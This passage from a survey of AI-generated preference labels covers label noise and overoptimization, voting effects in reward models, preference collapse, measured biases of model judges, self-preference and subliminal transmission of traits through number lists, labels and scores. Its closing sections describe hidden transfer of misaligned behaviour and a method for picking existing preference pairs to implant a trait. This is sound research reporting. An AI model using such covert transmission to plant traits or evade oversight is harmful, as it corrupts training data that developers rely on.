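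To imitate human variability, the team assembled 13 simulated annotators from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, using a range of prompts. Two had instructions to favor long or short responses. This pool also agreed with the human majority 65% of the time and reproduced some average tastes well. People chose the longer response 62% of the time and the pool 64%. For responses with lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. But the pool's variability was still only 0.26, so for training the team flipped 25% of the labels at random, which raised it to 0.43.

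The team fitted a reward model to each kind of label and optimized policies against it, using methods that included proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With human labels, the policies' win rate against Davinci003 rose and then fell while their reward-model scores kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization. The win rate also rose and then fell with the pool and the flipped labels, but it did not decline with plain GPT-4 labels.

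This result is mainly about random error, because the flips caused most of the overoptimization. The 13 annotators without flips produced none, while a single GPT-4 prompt with flips seemed to produce some. The team chose a 25% flip rate because it was the lowest they tried that led to overoptimization. GPT-4 also judged the policies trained on its labels, so the absence of a decline only means that they kept improving by GPT-4's standards.

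The team also had people judge some of the policies against Davinci003:

| Labels used for training | Variability of the labels | Overoptimization | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with PPO | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt, with PPO | 0.10 | No | 50% |
| 13 simulated annotators and 25% flips, with PPO | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| None (starting model) | – | – | 44% |

The noisy simulation was useless as a source of training labels but good as a simulator of human feedback. It ranked 11 systems almost exactly as human labels and human evaluation did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the systems that the team hadn't trained. A simulator needs to reproduce the noise in human labels so that a method that breaks down on real labels also breaks down in simulation. When the goal is to train a good model, that noise does harm because each flipped label pushes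 the policy in the wrong direction.

Noise can't explain all the results in the table, because human labels were more than three times as variable as GPT-4's and still produced the best policy. GPT-4's repeated departures from human opinion probably did more harm than the crowdworkers' inconsistency. The policy trained on human labels may also have benefited from having the same group supply the labels and judge the results. The size of the gap is specific to 2023, when GPT-4 was new and the policy was small even for its time.

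### What one score does with hidden groups

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less.

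Suppose 80% of users each gain 1 unit of value when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and the other 20% each lose 10. Users then lose an average of 1.2 units each when it is left out. But each user's choice counts once in the data, however much is at stake, so leaving the grant out wins by four to one.

With more than two responses, scores may not follow the majority either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if the data cover all pairs equally and the model can fit any set of scores, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by Borda count. This is a voting rule that ranks each option by its average share of the vote against the others. Suppose 55% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A:

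| Answer | Share preferring it to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% over B, 55% over C | 55% |
| B | 45% over A, 100% over C | 72.5% |
| C | 45% over A, 0% over B | 22.5% |

B gets the highest score, although 55% of people prefer A to B. A labelling model that uses these scores will record B as the winner every time it compares the two. B is arguably the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the developer may not realize that the training method produces this result. A's supporters can also make A win by falsely reporting that they prefer C to B, which lowers B's average to 45%.

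### Preference collapse

Training the policy can distort a split even if the reward model represents it perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, begin with a policy that maximizes reward and has no KL penalty. It always gives the highest-scoring response, so a split of 51% to 49% becomes 100% to 0%. Adding the penalty prevents this but doesn't restore the original split. For the example with 55% support for A, the best policy has these odds:

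$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\times\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

If the starting policy is equally likely to write A or B and $\tau=1$, the trained policy writes A 55% of the time. At $\tau=0.1$ it writes A 88% of the time. At $\tau=0.02$, the value AlpacaFarm used for PPO on human labels, it would write A over 99.99% of the time, though in practice training stops well before it reaches that point. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes the same point about DPO. If people have no strong preference between two synonyms, the best policy under either method still uses one of them nearly all the time.

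The starting policy also affects the result. If it is nine times as likely to write B as A, then at $\tau=1$ the trained policy writes A only 12% of the time, although most people prefer A. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting policy gives one response almost no chance and the trained policy practically never writes it, even if most people prefer it.

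In tests on two small models, Xiao and colleagues found that the starting policy often gave one of two sampled responses nearly all the probability. They suspect that length is a cause, since longer texts are less probable. But a policy can express the same opinion in many wordings, so a lopsided result between two exact texts doesn't show that an opinion has disappeared.

Matching the split in people's preferences isn't always desirable. If 55% of users prefer answer A and 45% prefer B, a chatbot that knows nothing about its users pleases 55% of them by always answering A. If it answers A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time, it pleases only 50.5%, because $0.55^2+0.45^2=0.505$. Matching matters more when someone uses the model to find out what people think, as in Xiao and colleagues' example of a restaurant chain deciding whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. A chatbot that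 can ask a follow-up question also benefits from training data that show which answers are contested.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which makes the best policy reproduce the reward model's shares exactly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}$$

To avoid nonsense, the method is limited to responses that the starting policy is reasonably likely to produce. It reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% in one model and 41% in the other. In the first, responses also became more than twice as long, and entropy, a measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Also, a policy that reproduces a reward model's shares is only as representative as the reward model, which may have been trained on hard labels.

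### Soft labels, margins and distributions

A developer can avoid some of these losses by storing a soft label, the probability $q$ that A is better, instead of a bare choice. The student then minimizes

$$-q\log\sigma(d)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(d)=q$, so a label of 0.55 keeps the score difference at 0.20 however often it appears. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists three ways to get such a number from a prompted judge: asking repeatedly and averaging the answers, asking for a numerical score, or reading the probabilities the judge assigns to its two possible answers. A reward model's two scores already imply a probability, and *C2-DPO* (2025) shows how to use such labels in DPO-style training.

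Soft labels record how strongly the labelling model favours one answer, but that may not reflect how divided people are. The model could be 99% sure that most people prefer A when the actual split is 55 to 45. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), the reward model produces both an average and a spread, but the spread represents the model's confidence in its own score. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models generally struggled to predict human disagreement. Developers often can't check how well a model predicts disagreement because, as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out, most tasks, including choosing between chatbot answers, lack repeated human labels.

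A simpler option is to let the judge abstain. In AlpacaFarm, ChatGPT sometimes replied that neither response was better and that the choice came down to taste. Dubois and colleagues instead forced it to choose by lowering the probability of words like "Neither". But abstention has its own problems. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave models an "Unknown/Hard to Say" option, and the most common mismatch for most models was choosing it when an individual annotator had taken a side.

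Padmakumar and colleagues tried using simulated disagreement to adjust human labels. For each training pair, they sampled ten judgments from Llama 3 70B and turned them into a margin $m$, which is 1 if all ten agree and 0 if they split evenly. They trained a reward model to minimize $-\log\sigma(d-m)$, which calls for a larger score difference $d$ when the simulated judgments agree. The correlation with estimated human preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on questions with one. The test set had 150 pairs, so a gain this small could be chance.

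A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on a mix of judgments, some made under instructions to favor helpful responses and others under instructions to favor harmless ones. The model wasn't told which instructions applied to each judgment, but it gave uncertain scores where the two goals conflicted. Zhang and colleagues built versions that learn from all the raters' judgments of each pair. These scored 0.58 to 0.65 on a test of spotting pairs that raters disagreed about, while ordinary reward models scored below 0.50. The version that best predicted individual choices was about as accurate as an ordinary reward model. These models recover only some of the information about disagreement, and they need several people to judge each training pair.

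### Simulating individual raters

Instead of using one model judge to represent a crowd, a developer could simulate each person in it. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators and 4,200 judgments about which of two responses was more helpful or more harmless. Annotators could choose either response or neither. For each person, a language model was given one to eight of their earlier judgments and predicted new ones. Some prompts also included the person's spoken reasoning or a log of what they had clicked and read.

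These examples raised average accuracy across all versions from 45.2% to 48.0% on harmlessness and from 49.6% to 51.0% on helpfulness. The spoken reasoning helped most, while the logs often made predictions worse. The recommended version, which used eight examples with reasoning, reached 58.1% on harmlessness, 9.9 points more than the same model without examples, and gained 5.8 points on helpfulness.

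The simulation did only slightly better than chance at the harder task of predicting an annotator's choice when it differed from the majority's. On these items, which made up 20–23% of the total, it was right 36–37% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. As He and colleagues note, always predicting the majority view would be wrong on all of them. Overall, the simulation did not reliably beat always predicting each person's most common choice.

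The simulation was also least accurate for the annotators who disagreed with others most often, so it worked best for people whose views the majority label already reflected. The study used language models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

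## Biases that pass from the labelling model to the trained model

A labelling model may have preferences that people lack, or stronger versions of preferences they share. It applies them to every pair, so collecting more labels doesn't average them out. A model trained on the labels can't distinguish these preferences from signs of real quality.

### How a slight preference for length grows

Length is a good example because it is easy to measure and a policy can change it on any prompt. Suppose a judge scores answers mainly on quality, but its scores also have a correlation of 0.2 with length. If scores and lengths follow bell curves, the judge prefers the longer of two random answers with probability

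$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin 0.2}{\pi}\approx 0.56$$

A developer would have to check nearly 300 labels to be reasonably sure that this wasn't chance.

Now suppose the policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt and the developer pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, as in *BEACON*. The highest score is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer is $0.2\times 1.77=0.35$ standard deviations longer than average, and the rejected one is shorter by the same amount. The chosen answer is now longer in about 69% of pairs. With the same judge, picking extreme scores widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers in everything that contributes to the score, including length.

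A reward model fitted to these pairs learns length as a feature. Suppose it attributes most of the difference to quality and adds only 0.2 points for each standard deviation of extra length. If two answers are otherwise equal and differ by one standard deviation, the longer one then has a 55% chance of winning. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies the starting policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\tau)$. If quality is unrelated to length, this moves the whole bell curve of lengths:

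$$\text{shift in average length}=\frac{0.2}{\tau}\ \text{standard deviations}$$

At $\tau=1$ the shift is small, but at $\tau=0.1$ it is 2 standard deviations. If the starting policy's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, the trained policy's answers average 320 words, which is longer than about 98% of the starting policy's answers. A real reward model may stop rewarding length at some point, which would limit the growth.

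### Biases in judges from 2024 to 2026

To measure such preferences, researchers change something irrelevant about an answer and check whether the judge's verdict changes. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this for twelve attributes, one at a time, in a test called JudgeBiasBench. They start with pairs of answers from which people have picked the better one. For the length test, a language model makes the worse answer wordier and the better one terser while keeping the content as close as possible to the original. A second model then discards any pair in which the rewriting seems to have changed which answer is better, leaving 291 pairs. They then measure the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong.

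| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Order of answers | Stated race | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% | 21.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% | 29.5% | 22.2% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 38.2% | 35.2% | – | 39.3% | 23.3% |
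| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 15.5% | 20.4% | – | 21.1% | 11.4% |

The usual accuracy test would not distinguish the two reward models, because both score 83% on the original pairs, but one is about twice as easy to mislead. The race test puts a sentence such as "I am black" before the better answer, which led one reward model not shown here to reverse 55% of its correct verdicts.

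These percentages also include some random changes. Across all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, a net loss of 2% of its 4,504 verdicts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the net loss was 22%. Much of the stronger judge's apparent bias is therefore instability, which harms training less because it partly averages out.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested newer judges in October 2026 and subtracted the changes that occur when a judge sees the same prompt twice. It compared seven language models with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. At the median, a judgment from a 2026 language model cost 37 times as much as one from a decision model, which gives developers a strong reason to use decision models for labelling.

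Contrary to the usual account of length bias, all five language models from 2026 marked answers down for padding, although GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured it. When the team padded the better answer, the 2026 judges often switched to one that was less clear than the unpadded original. Training on labels from a current judge may therefore make a policy too brief rather than too wordy. Position bias has also nearly disappeared from these models. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for the two judges from 2024.

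Emotional tone still had a strong effect. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and language models from 2026 were also affected. Some of this effect may be justified, because the rewrites could have made the answers less clear.

Turning a language model into a decision model can add bias. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the language model Qwen3.8-27B. The same claim changed 26 and 27 in 100 beyond chance for two decision models built on it.

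A bias can also change scores without changing any verdicts. Four of the cues, including tone and the order of answers, each moved the typical decision model's probability by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts without changing its verdict. These shifts would not appear in hard labels, which record only the verdict, but soft labels and rewards would pass them on to the trained model.

### Which biases a student can learn

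The trained model can learn the labelling model's preferences for length, tone or formatting because these are properties of the response. If the developer shows the answers in random order, the trained model can't learn position bias (a preference for whichever answer came first) because the training data don't record the order. The bias then acts as random error. It becomes systematic if, for example, the answers from one model always come first.

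Showing the labelling model each pair of responses in both orders and averaging its probabilities removes position bias. Lukassen and colleagues found that this doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

Some biases are specific to a judge. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied how citations affect choices between two answers to a scientific question. They used researchers' comparisons from two collections, 12,249 from SciArena and 169 from ResearchQA, and had four open models judge the same pairs. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of an answer changed its chance of winning, with the other features held constant.

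On SciArena, people slightly preferred answers with fewer citations. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's citation count relative to its competitor's lowered its chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. For Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained to judge, the drop was 12.8 points. Two of the other judges showed no clear preference. People on ResearchQA also penalized answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, by 10.1 points, but the judges did not penalize these as strongly.

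A judge's overall rate of agreement with people doesn't show which kinds of answers it misjudges. For example, two judges could each match people on 70% of pairs, but one could make most of its mistakes on heavily cited answers and the other on long ones. Policies trained on their labels could then turn out quite different.

### Whether people are less biased

People also like long answers and tidy lists, so such a bias in the labelling model isn't by itself a reason to prefer human labels. In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer response about as often as the simulated annotators did.

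The study of citations shows that people's preference for longer answers can be stronger or weaker than the judges'. On ResearchQA, an increase of one standard deviation in relative length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points with people and by 5.9 to 11.2 points with three of the four judges. The fourth, Skywork, showed no clear preference. On SciArena, people had no clear preference about length, but several judges favored longer answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that the annotators, the instructions and the responses account for the difference. The ResearchQA figure is uncertain because it comes from 169 comparisons between the same two models.

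Whether a labelling model's behaviour counts as a bias depends on what the labels are meant to measure. If people chose longer answers because they wanted the detail, a labelling model that ignores length misses part of what they wanted. But if they chose them because long answers look thorough at a glance, that model's labels are better than theirs, even though it agrees with them less often.

Human raters have the advantage that their biases vary, so hiring different raters changes the mix of preferences in the data. A million labels from one judge model all reflect the same biases.

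### Self-preference and preference leakage

A judge model may favor its own answers. This is difficult to measure because a strong model's answers may in fact be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, therefore compared only answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

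Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time. When both answers came from other models, it chose any given one 43% of the time, so its self-preference was 31 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite bias, choosing its own answers 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%. Of the 20 models, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three showed little preference.

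Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general preferences for length or style, but it only corrects for judges whose verdicts change when the order of the answers changes. A judge that rates bullet points highly and also writes in them will still appear to favor itself. The distinction between self-preference and style preference hardly matters for training data, because the labels will favor bullet points either way.

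Self-preference would be especially harmful on tasks that people still do better than the judge. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. If a judge that favors its own output compared human and model answers to such tasks, some of its labels would train the student to reject the better answer.

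Self-preference most obviously affects the labels when the labelling model compares its own answers with others. Even when none of the answers are its own, as in GPT-4.1's judging of open models' responses for Olmo 3, the labelling model may favor those most like what it would have written.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports evidence of this wider preference. It measures two models' similarity by how often they give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, after allowing for their accuracy. Across the judges tested, the average correlation between the score a judge gave a model and the model's similarity to that judge was 0.84. Accuracy could explain part of this, since less accurate models also tend to be less similar to a strong judge. But the link remained after controlling for accuracy, even for the best judges, and was stronger for judges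 with fewer than 32 billion parameters.

Researchers call a judge's bias toward particular families of models "preference leakage". This bias can make training on a judge's labels look more successful than it is. The labels make the student more like the judge, so if the same judge or a closely related model then evaluates the student, the score rises partly because of the resemblance. This could have contributed to the steady improvement in GPT-4's evaluations of AlpacaFarm policies trained on GPT-4's labels.

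### Mistakes that the judge and the student share

Similar models also tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. Suppose the student and the judge both learned from web pages that wrongly recommend hot water for wine stains. If the student suggests hot water in only one of two answers, the judge doesn't treat this as an error and chooses between them on some other basis, such as tone. Its label then favors the answer with the bad advice about half the time. The judge has no bias toward hot water, but its labels can't correct the student's mistake.

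Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant changes misled different judges on largely the same prompts. The correlation between the prompts' effects on decision models and on 2026 language models was 0.95, and the prompt accounted for about 40% of the variation in whether a verdict changed. Five of the eight decision models came from the Qwen family, but the language models came from several companies. A developer who adds a second judge as a check may therefore get less protection than expected. For some prompts, the rewriting may have made the better answer worse, in which case the judges were right to change their verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues point out that only human judgments of the same prompts could show whether this happened.

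An older study, *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern between a labelling model and a reward model. The small reward model was trained partly on 160,800 pairs of responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, but it still disagreed with the recorded human choice on 26% of those pairs. When GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses independently, it agreed with people on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched the human choice both before and after training on these comparisons, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model failed to match it both times.

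The two models had the same disagreements with people although neither was trained on the other's labels. Both models might misjudge what is helpful in the same way, or the recorded human choices might be wrong. Revel and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to ambiguous pairs. A developer who had only the two models could not tell these explanations apart and would find the models' agreement reassuring.

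### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model would be biased even with perfect labels, because it starts as a pretrained language model and keeps some of that model's tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) measures this by giving a reward model a prompt and having it score every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as a possible response. The paper then uses methods from the psychology of language to determine which values the highest- and lowest-scoring words express.

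Public reward models built on Meta's Llama models differed systematically in their values from those built on Google's Gemma models. Researchers traced the differences to the probabilities that the underlying models assigned to words, first in the instruction-tuned versions and ultimately in the pretrained ones. Public reward models also differ in their training data, so the researchers trained their own on different base models, controlling for the source and quantity of data, and found that the differences recurred.

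This experiment provides clear evidence of a bias in a trained model that did not come from its labels. It also means that replacing a judge's labels with human ones would not fully remove the bias. When a developer uses such a reward model to label new pairs, its inherited preferences become part of the data, and a student built on a different base model could then learn them. The experiment did not test that last step, and scores for single words may not predict how a reward model ranks whole answers. (Labels can also transmit traits they don't mention at all, which is a separate effect.)

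### Removing the bias from the judge

Developers can reduce a judge's bias by changing how they question it. Yang and colleagues took judges that strongly favoured their own answers or were biased against them, and had them choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most of these criteria won. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

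Zhou and colleagues retrained judges instead. They trained them to reject added answers that combined a subtle error with an attractive but irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. For a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct verdicts that the biases reversed fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the added answers reduced it only to 20.7%. Results on general tests of judging were mixed but mostly similar.

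The retraining may have overcorrected. When the team added the irrelevant features, the original judge's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 61.4%, while the retrained judge's rose from 72.1% to 77.4%. If the retrained judge had ignored the features, its accuracy should have stayed about the same, so it may have learned to penalize answers that had them. That helps when the worse answer has the feature, as was the case for attractive features in both training and testing, but it would hurt when a good answer is confident or well formatted. Lukassen and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend adding each feature to the better answer as well.

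Removing one bias may not improve the labels. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied open models used as judges. In each model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, they found a direction that corresponded to answer length. Deleting this direction removed the preference for longer answers, but the judges did not agree with people more often.

Mukherjee and Sitaram got better results with a different method. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict human choices from a judge's activations. They tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark where the more polished answer is the worse one by design. The judges' verdicts matched human choices on 46% of pairs, while the probe's predictions matched on 85%. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probe still matched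 on 69%. So the judges' activations often contained useful information that their verdicts didn't reflect.

### Whether students become biased, and whether better judges help

Most of these experiments test only the judge. Of the few that also train a student, some don't measure whether it picked up the judge's bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on deliberately biased answers that judges had scored highly, then having two judges score its answers to 92 new questions. Training on just ten unbiased answers raised the average score from 8.06 to about 8.85 out of 10, so small data sets clearly influenced the student. But a judge's score can't show whether the student now writes in a biased way, especially if the judge has the same bias.

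Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this more directly by labeling the same pairs in three ways, using a judge's verdicts, the probe's predictions and the original human choices. They trained small policies on each set of labels with DPO, then used new pairs to measure how often each policy favored the answer people preferred.

| Benchmark and size of policy | Judge's verdicts | Probe | Human choices |
|---|---|---|---|
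| LLMBar, 1.5 billion parameters | 46% | 79% | 83% |
| LLMBar, 3 billion parameters | 63% | 78% | 86% |
| RewardBench 2, three combinations of judge and policy | 91–94% | 93–95% | 96% |

Better labels produced better policies by this measure, and the improvement was large where the judge's verdicts were poor. The evidence that the policies trained on verdicts learned a bias is weaker. The judge's labels on LLMBar were right only 53% of the time, and a result of 46% on 80 test pairs is consistent with guessing. The larger policy reached 63% with labels from the same judge, so any bias in those labels did not transfer fully.

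The experiment also doesn't show that the probe's labels produced unbiased policies. Always choosing the shorter answer matches people on about 80% of LLMBar pairs, roughly what the policies trained on the probe's labels achieved. On RewardBench 2, a classifier that sees only length is right 96% of the time. A policy could do well on either benchmark by learning a length bias that suits it. The test also measured only which existing answers a policy favors. To settle the question, researchers would have to train policies on labels from the same judge before and after debiasing, then have people compare the new answers at similar lengths.

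## Traits passed on through labels that do not mention them

A student model can learn a labelling model's preference for long answers because the answers in the training data differ in length. Models can also pick up traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits.

### Owls in number sequences

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls, using a system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation). They had this model continue lists of numbers and then fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1 on the lists. Afterwards the second copy was much more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* says that Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misaligned behavior by training a model on a misaligned model's written reasoning.

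Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting weights that teacher and student share. In simplified form, suppose that fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait by changing the starting weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On a prompt $x$, the teacher's outputs then differ from the starting model's by about $J_x\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how much each output changes with each weight. A student with the same starting weights takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference:

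$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J_x^{\top}J_x\,\Delta_T, \qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T=\eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta_T\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Since the last quantity can't be negative, the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if $x$ is only a request for numbers. If $\Delta_T$ also makes the teacher favor owls, the student is likely to acquire some of that preference. A student with other starting weights has a different $J_x$ and a different gap from the teacher, so the guarantee no longer holds.

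The argument doesn't cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt, because the two have the same weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for that case. On average, no prompt makes the teacher's number lists more probable than the prompt that produced them. A student can therefore fit the lists well by behaving as if it had that prompt.

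The effect is stronger when teacher and student start from the same weights, but it can still occur when they don't. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models on number lists and counted those that favored the teacher's animal more than any control student did. When teacher and student started as the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, and among them the animal's probability rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When the two Pythia models shared neither starting weights nor the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

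Some of the signal is how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies. The random numbers produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

### When the biased model only ranks

A list of numbers can hold hundreds of bits of information about the model that wrote it, while a preference label holds at most one. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether that one bit is enough to pass on a trait. An unbiased student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five continuations of each number list, and a second copy of the model acted as judge. The team measured how probable each continuation was when the judge was prompted to, for example, love cats, and subtracted the same figure for a neutral prompt. The continuation with the largest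 difference became the chosen response, and the one with the smallest became the rejected one. The team then trained the student on these pairs with DPO.

One control swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Another selected responses by their probability under the neutral prompt alone. The team tested the students by asking them, in 50 wordings, which of five animals was their favorite, and compared the probability that each student gave to the judge's animal. If the labels had no effect, each student would give that animal the higher probability on about half the questions.

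| Judge's animal | Normal labels ahead of neutral control | Swapped labels ahead of neutral control | Normal labels ahead of swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| Lion | 96% | 4% | 96% |
| Panda | 44% | 28% | 52% |

The labels transmitted the preference for cats and lions but not clearly for pandas. Relative to the control, normal labels raised the preference for the judge's animal by 5.5 for cats, 9.5 for lions and 0.3 for pandas, presumably in percentage points of probability. The comparison with swapped labels is the cleanest, because the neutral control also trained its student to write more typical number lists. The published margins of error cover only variation among the 50 wordings, not variation from retraining the students.

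Magistrali and colleagues measured probabilities instead of sampling answers, so it is unclear how often the students would have named a different animal. They also report that the effect grows when the trained student writes new lists for a second round. It did with ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, but with DPO it shrank for all three animals.

Developers don't usually get labels by subtracting one set of probabilities from another. When Magistrali and colleagues instead asked the prompted judge which of two lists better matched its "inner preferences", students trained on its choices beat students trained on swapped labels on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. The labels did affect the students, though in the wrong direction, since 0% is as far from chance as 100%. Magistrali and colleagues instead interpret the result as a failure to transmit the trait.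 A judge fine-tuned to prefer the animal did better for lions and pandas but not for cats.

### When the biased model only gives scores

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) studied a judge that scores responses while the student trains. It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method in which the student writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how each one's score compares with the others. The students were small Llama and Qwen models, which wrote lists of invented words or numbers in groups of eight. The judge was the student's own starting model, either prompted to love an animal or fine-tuned to prefer it. Each list's score was its log-probability under the judge.

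A student trained on labels from a judge that prefers a certain animal also changes for many unrelated reasons, such as learning the required format. Kim and Choi therefore trained students in pairs. Both students had the same starting weights and prompts, but their judges preferred different animals, such as elephants and tigers. Subtracting one student's change from the other's cancels the changes common to both. The subtraction was essential because the common changes varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the trait effect.

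The experiment covered 46 usable combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. In 17 of them, the students diverged toward their judges' preferences by more than chance would explain, after correction for the number of tests. The effects were small. Typically, if one student gave the two animals equal probability, the other would give the animal its judge preferred about 52%.

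In two of the combinations, Kim and Choi also gave both students the average of the two judges' scores. The students changed as much overall as before, but the trait no longer transferred, which is good evidence that the difference between the judges' scores caused the transfer. Replacing the scores with ranks made no detectable difference, so the order of the responses was enough to transfer the trait.

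The effect rarely showed up in the students' answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve combinations and found a shift in two, where the paired students differed by about 1 and 2 percentage points in how often they chose the judge's animal. With twelve tests, shifts like these could easily be due to chance.

For a small training step, they describe the effect of the scores as

$$\text{change in the student's preference}\;\approx\;\eta\sum_i A_i k_i$$

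where $A_i$ is the score of list $i$ relative to its group and $k_i$ is how far the student moves towards the judge's animal when training makes that list more likely. A trait gets through only if the judge tends to give high scores to lists with a high $k_i$. Judges of invented words favored letters from their animal's name, and judges of numbers favored larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Changing the prompt from "You love" to "You hate" left most of the number preferences in place. The judge may therefore be transmitting the effect of having an animal's name in its prompt as much as any liking for the animal.

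Judges from the other model family and larger judges with 8 billion parameters also scored lists differently depending on the judge's animal. But they favored different lists from the ones that influenced the student, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any combination.

They then prompted judges to value rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and tested twelve combinations. By the end of training, four showed a clear shift toward the judge's trait and two showed a clear shift away from it. The share of questions on which the students would choose the judge's trait, based on their probabilities, changed by at most one percentage point.

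### Choosing which existing pairs to keep

A developer could also give a model a trait without biased responses or biased labels, by selecting certain pairs from an ordinary preference data set. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, call their method for this Logit-Linear Selection. It takes a system prompt $s$ that describes the desired trait and measures how much the prompt increases a model's preference for the response that the data set already marks as chosen:

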